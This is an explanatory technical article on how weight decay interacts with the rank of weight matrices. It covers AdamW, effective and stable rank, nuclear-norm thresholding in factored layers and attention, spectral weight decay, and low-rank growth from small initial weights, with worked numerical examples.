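# Weight decay and the emergence of low-rank and singular structure in neural network training

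## What are weight decay, rank, and the accumulation and compression phases?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, most of which are entries in matrices that turn one list of numbers into another. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. Weight decay also shrinks each weight by a small fraction of its current size at every step. Engineers use it mainly to keep weights from growing without limit and to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples but does badly on new ones.

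Weight decay makes a network's weights smaller, and in many experiments networks trained with it also change in two stages. A network first fits its data while its weights grow. Then, with almost no error left to correct, it keeps changing until its weight matrices act along fewer directions than before. Researchers do not yet know how much of this later change weight decay causes, whether the change explains better performance on new examples, or whether large language models go through it at all.

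### Two updates and a decay time

For a weight w, the gradient g is the rate at which the loss rises as w rises. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates g from a small batch of examples and updates the weight by w ← w − ηg, where the learning rate η sets the size of each step.

An L2 penalty alters the loss. Training now minimises the original loss plus (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. The penalty adds λw to the gradient of each weight, so the step becomes

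w ← w − η(g + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − ηg.

On the right-hand side, the weight first shrinks by a fraction ηλ and then takes a gradient step on the original loss. For plain SGD, penalising squared weights (L2 regularisation) and shrinking the weights at each step (weight decay) are therefore equivalent, and many software libraries use the two names interchangeably.

The equivalence breaks down for Adam, a widely used training algorithm. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for recent gradients and v for their squares, and moves the weight by −η·m/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v gives weights with large gradients and weights with small gradients steps of similar size. Under an L2 penalty, the term λw enters the averages along with everything else, and Adam rescales it too. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*,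 proposed to keep the shrinkage apart from the rescaling. Their algorithm, AdamW, makes the step

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η·m/(√v + ε),

with m and v computed from the gradient of the original loss alone.

For example, suppose two weights both equal 1, λ = 0.01, and their gradients have typical sizes of 10 and 0.1. Under Adam with an L2 penalty, the shrinking part of the step is roughly 0.001η for the first weight and 0.1η for the second. Under AdamW it is 0.01η for both. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that when an optimiser rescales gradients unevenly, no L2 coefficient reproduces decoupled decay. In a simplified case where the rescaling never changes, they found that decoupled decay corresponds to a penalty that multiplies each squared weight by its rescaling factor, so weights with a history of large gradients count for more. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) points out that momentum,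 which means stepping along a running average of gradients, is enough on its own to break the equivalence between L2 penalties and decoupled decay. A theorem about networks that minimise a loss plus an L2 penalty therefore does not automatically cover a network trained with AdamW.

Conventions for λ also vary. Loshchilov and Hutter originally wrote the shrinkage as (1 − λ), without the learning rate. The PyTorch library multiplies λ by the learning rate, as in the formula above, according to its *AdamW* documentation. With η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 removes 10 per cent of a weight per step under the original convention and 0.01 per cent under PyTorch's.

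A weight that receives no gradient keeps a fraction (1 − ηλ)ⁿ of its size after n steps, which is very nearly e^(−ηλn). The decay time is the number of steps the weight takes to shrink by a factor of e, to about 37 per cent of its size, and it equals 1/(ηλ). Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, with a learning rate η of 0.001 and a weight decay λ of 1. Weight decay removed 0.1 per cent of every weight at each step, so the decay time was 1,000 steps. A weight that received no gradient for 5,000 steps would have kept less than 1 per cent of its size.

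The same quantity also measures how long a network retains what it has learnt. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) showed that AdamW's weights are a running average of its past updates over 1/(ηλ) steps. An update made several decay times ago has almost no effect on the current weights unless later gradients have renewed it. This single number is enough only while the learning rate stays constant. Most long runs lower η during training, and a weight that receives no gradient then shrinks according to λ times the sum of all the learning rates so far. *Straight to Zero* (2025), which gives 0.1 as the typical λ in language-model training, therefore warns against using the value of ηλ at a single moment to judge how much an early update still contributes.

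### Measuring how many directions a matrix uses

Every matrix has a set of mutually perpendicular input directions that it maps to mutually perpendicular output directions. Its singular values are the factors by which it scales vectors along those input directions. A matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 0.2 turns a ball of radius 1 into an ellipsoid with half-axes of those lengths, so the ellipsoid is nearly flat in the third direction.

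The rank is the number of non-zero singular values, here 3. It is of little use for describing a trained network, because training rarely brings a singular value to exactly zero, and a value of 0.000001 counts as much as a value of 3. Yet small singular values can have very little effect on what a matrix does. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation of Large Models* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) restates the classical result that the best approximation of rank r keeps the r largest singular values, and its squared error is the sum of the squares of the rest. Dropping the 0.2 gives a squared error of 0.04, while the squares of all three singular values sum to 10.04.

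Researchers therefore use smooth substitutes. Roy and Vetterli's *The Effective Rank* (2007) defines one by dividing each singular value by the sum of all of them, treating the resulting shares as probabilities, and taking the exponential of their entropy. In the example, the shares are 0.714, 0.238 and 0.048, their entropy is 0.727, and the effective rank is e^0.727, or about 2.07. The effective rank always lies between 1 and the rank, and it equals the rank only when all the non-zero singular values are the same. In a small network that Mehendale and Chopra trained, the random starting matrix had an effective rank of about 115 out of a possible 128.

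The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square, which here is 10.04/9, or about 1.12. It also lies between 1 and the rank, and *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) recommends it for numerical work because, unlike the rank, it changes continuously with the matrix. Some authors call the stable rank "effective rank" or "numerical rank", as *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) notes, but the two measures can differ widely, as they do in this example.

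The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, which is 4.2 in the example. *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2020) lists it alongside the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. The nuclear norm measures size rather than counting directions, but it is used in the theory of why weight decay lowers rank. The table gives all four measures for the example and three altered versions of it.

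| Measure | Formula, with singular values σ | 3, 1, 0.2 | All halved: 1.5, 0.5, 0.1 | Smallest removed: 3, 1, 0 | Largest doubled: 6, 1, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | number of σ above zero | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ p ln p), with p = σ/Σσ | 2.07 | 2.07 | 1.75 | 1.69 |
| Stable rank | Σσ² / (largest σ)² | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.03 |
| Nuclear norm | Σσ | 4.2 | 2.1 | 4 | 7.2 |

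Halving every singular value does not change the first three measures. Decay alone also shrinks all the singular values in proportion, because it multiplies the whole matrix by (1 − ηλ). Any fall in effective rank must therefore come from the combination of decay with the gradient of the loss, which maintains some directions and not others.

The last column carries a warning. Effective rank can fall because one direction has grown, without any direction having shrunk.

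"Low-rank" is a loose term. Balzano and colleagues distinguish low rank in a network's weights, in its gradients, in its activations (the outputs of its layers) and in the small matrices added for fine-tuning. Here the term refers to the weight matrices unless stated otherwise.

### Two meanings of "singular"

In linear algebra, a square matrix is singular when its rank is less than its size, which means it maps at least one direction to zero. Every matrix has singular values, whether or not it is singular. In statistics, a setting of a model's parameters is singular when the Fisher information matrix at that setting is singular. This matrix has a row and a column for every parameter.

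For a model that assigns probability p to an output, the entry of the Fisher matrix F for parameters wᵢ and wⱼ is the average over the data of (∂log p/∂wᵢ)(∂log p/∂wⱼ). For a direction u in parameter space, uᵀFu measures how sharply the model's predictions change with a small movement along u. *The Cramér-Rao inequality on singular statistical models I* (2017) calls a point singular if F is degenerate there, meaning that uᵀFu is zero for some direction u, so moving along u does not change the predictions to leading order.

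A simple example is the model y = abx, with two weights a and b, one input x, and random noise of variance 1 added to the output. If x² averages 1, the Fisher matrix has b² and a² on its diagonal and ab in both off-diagonal entries. Its determinant is a²b² − (ab)², which is always zero. Its eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the predictions respond to movement along each eigenvector, are 0 and a² + b². The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction (a, −b), because raising a by 1 per cent and lowering b by 1 per cent leaves the product ab unchanged to first order. At a = b = 0, the other eigenvalue is also zero, so no small movement in any direction has a first-order effect on the predictions.

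Larger networks have the same freedom in many places. *Generalizing the Geometry of Model Merging Through Fréchet Averages* (da Silva, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) describes it for a product of two matrices GHᵀ, which stays the same if we replace G with GA⁻¹ and H with HAᵀ for any invertible matrix A. Transformer attention layers have symmetries of this kind.

Neither meaning of "singular" implies the other. In y = abx, with a = 2 and b = 3, each weight is a one-by-one matrix of full rank, yet the point is singular. In the single-layer model y = Wx, again with constant noise, the Fisher matrix depends only on the inputs, so if the inputs vary in every direction, the point is not singular even when W has rank 1. Singular points also differ from unidentifiable ones, where another parameter setting gives the same predictions. The model y = a³x is singular at a = 0, although no other value of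 a gives the same function. The model y = a²x is unidentifiable at a = 1 because a = −1 gives the same function, but it is not singular there.

Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, for models of this kind. In this theory, such a point has a learning coefficient, a number that measures the model's effective complexity there.

### Accumulation and compression

*Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, June 2026), a theoretical paper, uses the Fisher matrix F to divide training into two phases. It centers on dead directions, which are directions u along which uᵀFu falls to zero as the weights approach a setting that fits the data exactly.

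Section 12.1 of the paper defines the accumulation phase as the period when the network is fitting its data. Weight norms and activation scales rise, as does the smallest Fisher eigenvalue along any direction that might later become dead. The weights are not approaching a singular solution, so there is no descent to measure. A compression phase may follow if training continues after the network has fitted its data. The weight norm and the Fisher eigenvalue along the dead direction then fall as the network moves towards what Shirodkar regards as the minimal degenerate structure that still generalises.

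The model y = abx shows both on a small scale. Suppose the true slope is 0, so the data are pure noise and the best product ab is 0, and let a = b = t. The Fisher eigenvalue along the direction (1, 1) is 2t², which is also the squared norm of the weights. Both quantities rise as t grows and fall as t shrinks towards the singular point at the origin. If the true slope is instead 1, neither weight can reach zero without spoiling the fit, so the eigenvalue stays above zero. One may think of a large network as containing many such pairs, only some of which the fit depends on.

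The example also shows why the words "along a dead direction" matter. The model's other eigenvalue is zero throughout training, because a change in a can be offset by a change in b. In a network with symmetries of this kind, the smallest eigenvalue of the whole Fisher matrix would be zero in both phases, so it could not be used to distinguish them.

Shirodkar proves theorems about how fast the Fisher eigenvalue falls on an approach to a singular solution, but he does not prove that training makes such an approach. He calls the division into phases "a reading of training dynamics grounded in the grokking transition", and he does not derive which phase a given optimiser and training budget will occupy. His remark that single-pass training stays in the accumulation phase throughout is also an interpretation. He defines the phases by what moves in each, without mentioning weight decay, so any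 claim that decay drives the compression phase needs separate evidence.

The indicators also don't always move together. Mehendale and Chopra trained a small network with one hidden layer, and the effective rank of its first weight matrix fell from about 114 to 104 between steps 20,000 and 100,000, long after the network had fitted its data. Over the same period, the norm of that matrix rose from 731 to 1,059 because its leading singular values were growing, as in the last column of the table above. The network was compressing by its effective rank but still accumulating by its weight norm, so a report that a network "compressed" is hard to interpret without knowing which quantity the researchers measured.

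### Grokking and the kernel regime

Shirodkar's clearest example of the move from one phase to the other is grokking, the name Power and colleagues gave in 2022 to a rise in test accuracy long after training accuracy is nearly perfect. The standard example is modular addition, in which a network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 96 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 97. Mehendale and Chopra trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 9,409 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Every network had nearly perfect training accuracy by step 250, a quarter of one decay time. Of 30 networks with λ = 1, 29 reached 95 per cent test accuracy within 25,000 steps. They did so between steps 6,500 and 21,000 (6.5 to 21 decay times), depending on their random starting weights. Six others, with λ at 0.1 or 0.3, had memorised the training pairs but still failed on the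 rest when their runs ended at step 25,000. These results are consistent with the idea that decay determines when grokking happens, but grokking does not always require decay. The same researchers' single-hidden-layer network, trained with a different loss, grokked at around step 12,700 both with and without it.

In the kernel regime, also called the lazy regime, a network fits the data while its weights hardly move relative to their size. For small movements away from the starting weights w₀, the network's output is close to its starting output plus the sum, over all weights, of the change in each weight times the output's sensitivity to it at w₀. Those sensitivities act as fixed features, and training only chooses how much of each to use, as in ordinary linear regression. Large initial weights favour this regime, as the model y = abx illustrates. Gradient descent in very small steps, without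 decay, keeps a² − b² constant. If the true slope is 1 and training starts from a = 10 and b = 0, it ends with a ≈ 10.0005 and b ≈ 0.1, so the feature 10x barely changes and almost all of the fit comes from the change in b. If training starts from a = 0.1 and b = 0 instead, both weights end near 1, so the feature ax grows about tenfold. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), the solutions that networks reach from large initial weights often generalise poorly, and a slow drift under weight decay then reduces their norm and simplifies them. In y = abx with a large initial a, decay gradually shrinks a while the loss gradient raises b, which keeps ab ≈ 1, until the two weights are about equal.

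## Why does penalising squared weights favour low-rank solutions?

Penalising the squared weights of a single matrix does not in itself favour low-rank solutions. The squared entries of a matrix have the same sum as its squared singular values, so an L2 penalty adds (λ/2)σ² to the loss for each singular value σ. The slope of that term is λσ, which approaches zero as σ shrinks. If a direction helps to fit the data even slightly, the gradient of the data-fitting loss therefore keeps its singular value above zero.

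Networks multiply weight matrices, and weight decay penalises each matrix separately rather than their product. In effect, this penalises the product's singular values rather than their squares. The slope of this penalty stays the same however small a singular value becomes, so a small singular value can reach exactly zero, which lowers the product's rank.

### The smallest penalty for a given product

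In the model y = abx, many pairs (a, b) give the same product s = ab, but their penalties differ. Since (|a| − |b|)² is never negative, a² + b² is at least 2|ab|, with equality when |a| = |b|. For s = 4, the pair (4, 1) has a sum of squares of 17, while (2, 2) has 8. The smallest value of the penalty (λ/2)(a² + b²) is therefore λ|s|, which is proportional to the size of the product.

The same holds for matrices. Let W = ABᵀ, and write ‖A‖² for the sum of the squared entries of A. Let W = USVᵀ be the singular value decomposition, in which S is a diagonal matrix of singular values and the columns of U and V are the output and input directions. The nuclear norm ‖W‖* is the sum of the diagonal of S, that is, its trace. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, give the argument in one chain:

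‖W‖* = Tr(UᵀABᵀV) ≤ ‖A‖ ‖B‖ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²).

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second uses 2|ab| ≤ a² + b² applied to the two norms. Both become equalities when A = U√S and B = V√S, because the squared entries of each factor then add up to ‖W‖*. The smallest value of ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² over all factorisations of W is therefore 2‖W‖*, provided A and B have at least rank(W) columns.

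For a square matrix W with singular values 3, 1 and 0.2, the minimum sum of squared weights in A and B, subject to AB = W, is 8.4. Setting A = W and B to the identity matrix gives the same product, but the sum is 10.04 + 3 = 13.04.

The identity is much older than its use in deep learning. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (2025) describes it as a matrix version of the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. If both factors are the same matrix A, no inequality is necessary, because the squared entries of A always sum to the nuclear norm of AAᵀ.

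### A threshold on singular values

Suppose the product that fits the data best is s, with s > 0, and the penalised loss is

½(ab − s)² + (λ/2)(a² + b²).

At a minimum, the derivatives with respect to a and b are both zero:

(ab − s)b + λa = 0 and (ab − s)a + λb = 0.

Multiplying the first equation by a and the second by b, then subtracting, gives λ(a² − b²) = 0, so a and b have the same size. If they had opposite signs, the equations would have no solution except a = b = 0. Setting a = b = t leaves t(t² − s + λ) = 0. When s is greater than λ, the minimum is at t² = s − λ, and the origin is a saddle point. When s is λ or less, the origin is the only solution. In both cases,

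ab = max(s − λ, 0).

If a single weight w replaces the product ab, the loss is ½(w − s)² + (λ/2)w². Its minimum is at w = s/(1 + λ), which is zero only when s is zero.

Kobayashi and colleagues derive the same rule for a two-layer linear network whose inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The rule then applies separately to each singular value of the input-output correlation matrix. Balzano and colleagues give the matrix form of the rule, known as soft-thresholding. The table applies both formulas with λ = 0.5.

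| | First singular value | Second | Third | Rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 3 | 2.07 |
| One matrix | 2 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 3 | 2.07 |
| Product of two factors | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1.57 |

Weight decay shrinks every direction of the single matrix by a third and removes none, so the effective rank does not change. The factored model loses its weakest direction but keeps more of its strongest one than the single matrix does. Kobayashi and colleagues checked the prediction by training two 5-by-5 factors to match a target with singular values from 0.2 to 1. As they raised λ, each singular value of the product fell linearly to zero.

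The formula gives the limit of training, so where it gives zero, gradient descent approaches zero without reaching it. When a and b are equal and the steps are small, each step changes the product p = ab by about 2ηp(s − p − λ). For the target of 0.2, a small p therefore shrinks by about 0.6ηp per step, or by a factor of e every 0.83 decay times.

### More than two factors

For L numbers, the inequality between means gives a₁² + … + a_L² ≥ L|a₁a₂⋯a_L|^(2/L). Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L₂-regularized linear DNNs*, use the matrix version: if L matrices multiply to W, the smallest possible total of their squared entries is L times the sum of σ^(2/L) over the singular values of W. With the factor λ/2, the penalty on the product is

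(λL/2) Σ σ^(2/L).

(Balzano and colleagues print 2/L where this formula has L/2. The two agree only at L = 2.)

At L = 1 this is the ordinary squared penalty, and at L = 2 it is λ times the nuclear norm. For L ≥ 3 the exponent is below 1, so the penalty's slope grows without bound as σ approaches zero. As L increases, σ^(2/L) tends to 1 for every positive σ, so the sum tends to the rank. For singular values of 3, 1 and 0.2, the sum is 4.2 at L = 2, 3.42 at L = 3 and 2.97 at L = 10.

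With three factors and λ = 0.5, the target singular values 3, 1 and 0.2 become about 2.64, 0 and 0. The slope of the penalty is 0.5σ^(−1/3), which is smaller than the two-factor slope of 0.5 when σ is above 1 and larger when σ is below 1. The largest singular value therefore shrinks less than it does with two factors, while the middle one falls to zero. Balzano and colleagues summarise the effect of depth as more aggressive shrinkage, but in this example that applies only to the smaller values.

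*Structure-Preserving Network Compression Via Low-Rank Induced Training Through Linear Layers Composition* (Alkhouri, Zhang and Wang, 2024) bases a compression method on the formula. The method replaces each weight matrix with a product of several matrices during training with weight decay, then multiplies them back into one afterwards. In a ten-layer network that classified handwritten digits, a version with three factors per matrix kept its accuracy with 15 per cent of its singular values, while an ordinary version needed about 22 per cent. The factored network started from slightly lower accuracy, 97.7 per cent against 98.3.

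Extra factors also make the penalty non-convex. With one or two factors, the average of two matrices never has a larger penalty than the average of their penalties. With three or more, it can, and training can then stop at a poor solution. Wang and Jacot show that the origin, where all weights are zero, is then always a local minimum. Near the origin, the gain in fit from three small weights is proportional to their product abc, while the penalty is proportional to the sum of their squares, which is much larger. The weights of a deep linear network can therefore shrink to zero if they start very small, even when a good fit exists.

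A similar geometry appears in networks with nonlinear layers. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (Ongie and Parhi, 2026) studies the representation cost of a function, which is the smallest parameter penalty of any weights that produce it. ReLU units pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, so a unit with input weights w and output weight v contributes v·max(w·x, 0). Doubling w while halving v leaves this contribution unchanged. By the same inequality as before, the smallest value of ½(v² + ‖w‖²) under such rescaling is |v|‖w‖, so weight decay penalises the size of each unit's contribution rather than its square. This favours using few units, which limits rank only indirectly. For ReLU networks with more than two layers and at least two inputs and outputs, Ongie and Parhi prove that the set of functions with a representation cost of at most 1 is not convex. Their theorem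 does not bound the rank of any weight matrix.

### When the smallest norm is not the lowest rank

Even a perfect minimiser of the nuclear norm can miss the lowest rank. Matrix completion, the task of filling in missing entries, shows this with one unknown:

[[1, 2], [2, x]].

Suppose a linear network fits the three known entries and λ is small enough that decay affects only the choice of x. The matrix has rank one at x = 4, where the second row is twice the first. Its nuclear norm is √((x − 1)² + 16) for x up to 4, and x + 1 beyond that. The minimum is 4, at x = 1, where the singular values are 3 and 1. At x = 4 the only non-zero singular value is 5, so the norm is also 5. With two factors, weak decay therefore leads to x = 1 and a full-rank matrix.

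With three factors, the quantity to minimise is the sum of σ^(2/3) over the singular values. Its overall minimum is 2.92, at x = 4, compared with 3.08 at x = 1, so adding the third factor changes the solution from rank two to rank one.

Adding more factors does not always favour a low-rank solution. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) analyses a completion problem with a single unknown x, the matrix [[x, 1], [1, 0]]. Its two singular values multiply to 1 for every x, so for any power p, the sum of σᵖ is smallest when they are equal, which happens at x = 0. Every penalty in the family therefore favours a matrix with effective rank 2, the highest possible, even though the effective rank is about 1.06 at x = 10. For large completion problems, however, Wang and Jacot cite classical results that the nuclear norm recovers a low-rank matrix with high probability if enough entries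 are known.

When minima of different ranks coexist, the outcome also depends on how training moves between them. Wang and Jacot studied the matrix [[1, x], [ε, 1]], where the unknown entry x must equal 1/ε for the matrix to have rank one. For small ε, gradient descent on three or more factors almost always ended at a rank-two solution with a small x. They then proved that SGD using one randomly chosen known entry per step can jump from any minimum to the neighbourhood of one with lower rank, but never back, if the weight decay λ and learning rate η are small enough. SGD cannot jump back because the gradient on one factor's singular value is multiplied by the matching singular values of the other factors. When all of them are small, this gradient is much weaker than the decay, so a lost direction does not regrow.

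In one run with three factors and ε = 0.25, the second singular value collapsed around step 2,000, after about 60 decay times. Wang and Jacot warn that the average wait for a jump "can easily be absurdly large". Training for too long is also harmful, because the same theorem implies that SGD eventually reduces the rank to one or less, even if fitting the data requires a higher rank.

### General losses and the balancing of factors

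The threshold formula assumes a squared error and a linear network. Kobayashi and colleagues prove a result for any differentiable loss that depends on A and B only through their product. Consider two objectives:

loss(ABᵀ) + (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) and loss(W) + λ‖W‖*.

Their theorem states that A and B are a local minimum of the loss with squared weights penalised exactly when W = ABᵀ is a local minimum of the loss with the nuclear norm penalised, among matrices of rank at most the number of columns in A and B, and AᵀA = BᵀB. The last equation means that the columns of A have the same lengths, and the same angles between them, as the columns of B. It follows from setting the derivatives to zero. If G is minus the gradient of the unpenalised loss with respect to W, then λA = GB and λB = GᵀA at any stationary point, so λAᵀA and λBᵀB both equal AᵀGB.

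Wang and Jacot had already shown that the local minima match for linear networks of any depth, without the limit on rank. For two factors, this means that factorising a matrix adds no bad local minima. Training on A and B may still follow a different path from training on W, and where the loss has several minima, the two may reach different ones.

These results concern minima, but many networks stop training before they reach one. For those networks, it is more useful to know how quickly the factors become balanced. In y = abx, the loss gradient leaves a² − b² unchanged, while decay shrinks each square, and so their difference, at the rate 2ηλ. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that, for matrices and in the limit of very small steps, AᵀA − BᵀB after n steps is e^(−2ηλn) times its starting value, whatever the loss. The imbalance therefore falls by a factor of e every half decay time.

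In the earlier example that starts from a = 10 and b = 0, the difference a² − b² begins at 100. If λ is small enough to keep ab close to 1, the difference falls to about 0.25 after three decay times, which puts a near 1.06 and b near 0.94.

Kobayashi and colleagues also bound the gap between ‖ABᵀ‖* and ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) by an expression that goes to zero with the imbalance. If the weights stay bounded, the two objectives therefore converge to each other exponentially fast, even while the network is still fitting its data. The penalty starts to act like a nuclear norm within a few decay times, so nothing in the theorem delays the pressure towards low rank until the compression phase. How far the rank falls depends on how strongly the loss gradient supports each direction.

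The proof covers plain gradient descent. Kobayashi and colleagues show that with momentum, random noise and decoupled decay, the imbalance shrinks exponentially only until it reaches the level of the noise. They have no such guarantee for AdamW, but when they used it to train a two-layer transformer to recall pairs of tokens, the imbalance still vanished, vanishing faster with stronger decay.

### Why attention has this form

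Transformers contain products of exactly this kind. An attention layer represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a vector. To decide how much token j should draw on token i, it multiplies their vectors eᵢ and eⱼ by a key matrix W_K and a query matrix W_Q and takes the inner product of the results:

(W_K eᵢ)ᵀ(W_Q eⱼ) = eᵢᵀ(W_KᵀW_Q)eⱼ.

Only the product W_KᵀW_Q affects this score. A value matrix W_V and a projection matrix P then determine what information passes between the tokens, and they too act only through their product, PW_V. No nonlinearity separates the two matrices in either pair, so decay on the individual matrices becomes a nuclear-norm penalty on each product. The theorem does not apply to ReLU layers, because they have a nonlinearity between successive matrices. Many recent models rotate keys and queries according to their positions before comparing them, so their scores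 depend on more than one fixed product.

Kobayashi and colleagues found that stronger decay lowered the rank of both products in language models. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found the same, although the products in its models stayed close to full rank at the default decay.

The nuclear-norm identity also describes only the pair of factors with the smallest sum of squared weights for each product. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach that accounts for all pairs, where a Gaussian prior on the key and query weights plays the role of weight decay. The effective penalty on the product is then close to the nuclear norm for large singular values and to an ordinary squared penalty for small ones. If noisy training behaves more like sampling from the Bayesian posterior than like minimisation, there may be no sharp threshold below which singular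 values are set to zero.

### Spectral weight decay

If the low-rank pressure comes from a penalty on singular values, one can apply that penalty directly to a single matrix. Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, do this in two stages. The optimiser first takes its usual step on the loss, which gives a matrix Z with singular value decomposition USVᵀ. The method then sets

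W ← Z − ηλUVᵀ.

The matrix UVᵀ has the same singular vectors as Z, but its singular values all equal 1, so spectral decay subtracts ηλ from every singular value of Z. Ordinary decay multiplies them all by (1 − ηλ). Suppose ηλ = 0.01 and the gradient of the loss is zero. Spectral decay then reduces singular values of 3, 1 and 0.2 to zero after 300, 100 and 20 steps, while ordinary decay leaves all three at about 37 per cent of their original size after 100 steps.

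When a singular value is below ηλ, this update overshoots zero and reverses its sign, whereas soft-thresholding would set it to zero. Andriianov and colleagues accept this error because they can approximate UVᵀ with five rounds of matrix multiplication instead of computing a full decomposition at each step. In a model with 124 million parameters, exact thresholding produced nearly the same effective rank as this update and a slightly worse final loss. Here λ multiplies a nuclear norm, so its values are not comparable with those for ordinary weight decay.

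In a small language model with 257 million parameters, spectral decay with λ = 0.7 reduced the average effective rank by a factor of 2.17 compared with no decay, and raised validation loss, the loss on held-out text, by 1.10 per cent. At 500 million parameters, when the loss was allowed to rise by 4 per cent, the model trained with spectral decay could be compressed 1.89 times, compared with 1.14 times for ordinary decay. This gap would be expected if ordinary decay mostly rescales matrices that are not part of a linear product.

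To test whether low rank limits memorisation, Andriianov and colleagues also replaced 60 per cent of the labels on 3,000 images of handwritten digits with random ones. A feed-forward network trained on these images classified 63.6 per cent of clean test images correctly with spectral decay, 45.8 per cent with ordinary decay and 45.7 per cent with none. When only 10 per cent of the labels were random, spectral decay did no better than no decay. They also fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, on four text-classification tasks, penalising the change from its original weights. At 60 per cent label noise, spectral decay outperformed a squared penalty by 1.2 to 4.6 percentage points. These results fit the idea that fewer directions leave less room for memorising errors, but the experiments did not vary rank independently of the penalty.

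The effect of spectral decay depends on the optimiser and on when in training it is applied. With Muon, an optimiser that tends to produce matrices of high effective rank, a substantial reduction in rank led to a steep rise in loss. Applying spectral decay only after ordinary pretraining, during 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, lowered the effective rank of the 124-million-parameter model by 15.9 per cent but also raised its loss by 2.46 per cent.

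## Can networks become low-rank without weight decay?

Networks can become low-rank without weight decay. The best understood way this happens is through training that starts from very small weights. Gradient descent then builds up the directions of a weight matrix one after another, so the network is close to low rank for part of its training. Unlike this process, weight decay can also remove a direction that the network has already learnt.

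### Growth from small initial weights

In the model y = abx, let s be the product that fits the data best, start with a and b equal, and set λ to zero. In very small steps, gradient descent moves a at the rate (s − ab)b and b at the rate (s − ab)a. The product σ = ab therefore obeys

dσ/dt = (s − σ)(a² + b²) = 2σ(s − σ),

where t is the number of steps multiplied by η. While σ is small it grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to s, and it levels off as it nears s. From a starting value σ₀, it reaches half of s at t = ln(s/σ₀ − 1)/(2s).

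*From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) restates a 2014 result by Saxe and colleagues that extends this to two-layer linear networks. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the two layers start balanced and aligned with the target's singular directions, then each singular value of the product of the layers' weight matrices follows the equation separately. Starting from 0.001, singular values with targets of 3, 1 and 0.2 reach half their targets at times of about 1.3, 3.5 and 13.

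| Time t | First singular value | Second | Third | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 1.10 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.78 |
| 25 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 2.07 |

The effective rank first falls from 3 to 1.10, although no singular value has shrunk, and then rises to the target's 2.07 as the model learns the weaker directions. After learning one direction, training stays near a saddle point for a while before learning the next. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes the resulting loss curve as long plateaus separated by sharp drops.

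Min and Vidal (2025), in *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow*, calculate how long each stage lasts. They prove that a product UUᵀ stays within a chosen error of the target's best rank-k approximation during the kth time window. For the example above and an error of 0.1, their formulas give a rank-one window from about t = 1.9 to 2.3, a rank-two window from 5.7 to 11.5, and the full target from 28.5 on. Starting from 0.00001 instead lengthens the rank-one window from 0.4 to 1.9 units of time. The theorem requires the target's non-zero singular values to be distinct, since equal ones would grow together.

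Low rank in this example is temporary unless training stops. Stopping at t = 6 gives a good rank-two approximation with the two strong directions at almost full size. If training runs to t = 25 before weight decay with λ = 0.5 begins, soft-thresholding removes the third direction but also shrinks the other two.

With L layers, the growth law becomes dσ/dt = Lσ^(2−2/L)(s − σ). For a single matrix, the factor σ^(2−2/L) equals 1, so all three singular values reach half their final values at the same time, about t = 0.7. With three layers, they do so at about t = 3.1, 9.1 and 43. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* likens the effect of this factor to momentum, because it slows the growth of small singular values and speeds up that of large ones.

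These equations describe the product of the weight matrices, but the individual matrices can behave differently. Balzano and colleagues prove a theorem for deep linear networks in which each d-by-d layer starts as a rotation multiplied by a small number and the target has a much lower rank r. At least d − 2r singular values in each layer are then multiplied by about (1 − ηλ) at each step, so without weight decay they stay near their starting size. In a three-layer network whose singular values all start at 0.1, those in each layer stay near 0.1 in these directions, while the product's are only about 0.001.

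### When low rank lasts

Low rank can persist after the growth stage if a low-rank matrix already fits the data. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) describes gradient descent from very small weights as a greedy process that starts with simple solutions and raises the rank only when solutions of the current rank underfit the data.

Completing the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, x), where x is unknown, shows how the effect of small initialization differs from that of weight decay. When two factors start very close to zero, their product first grows into a rank-one matrix. That matrix fits the known entries with x = 4, so the gradient vanishes and the second direction stays negligible. Weak decay favours the full-rank matrix with x = 1. Adding it after the network has reached x = 4 would therefore slowly raise the rank from one to two.

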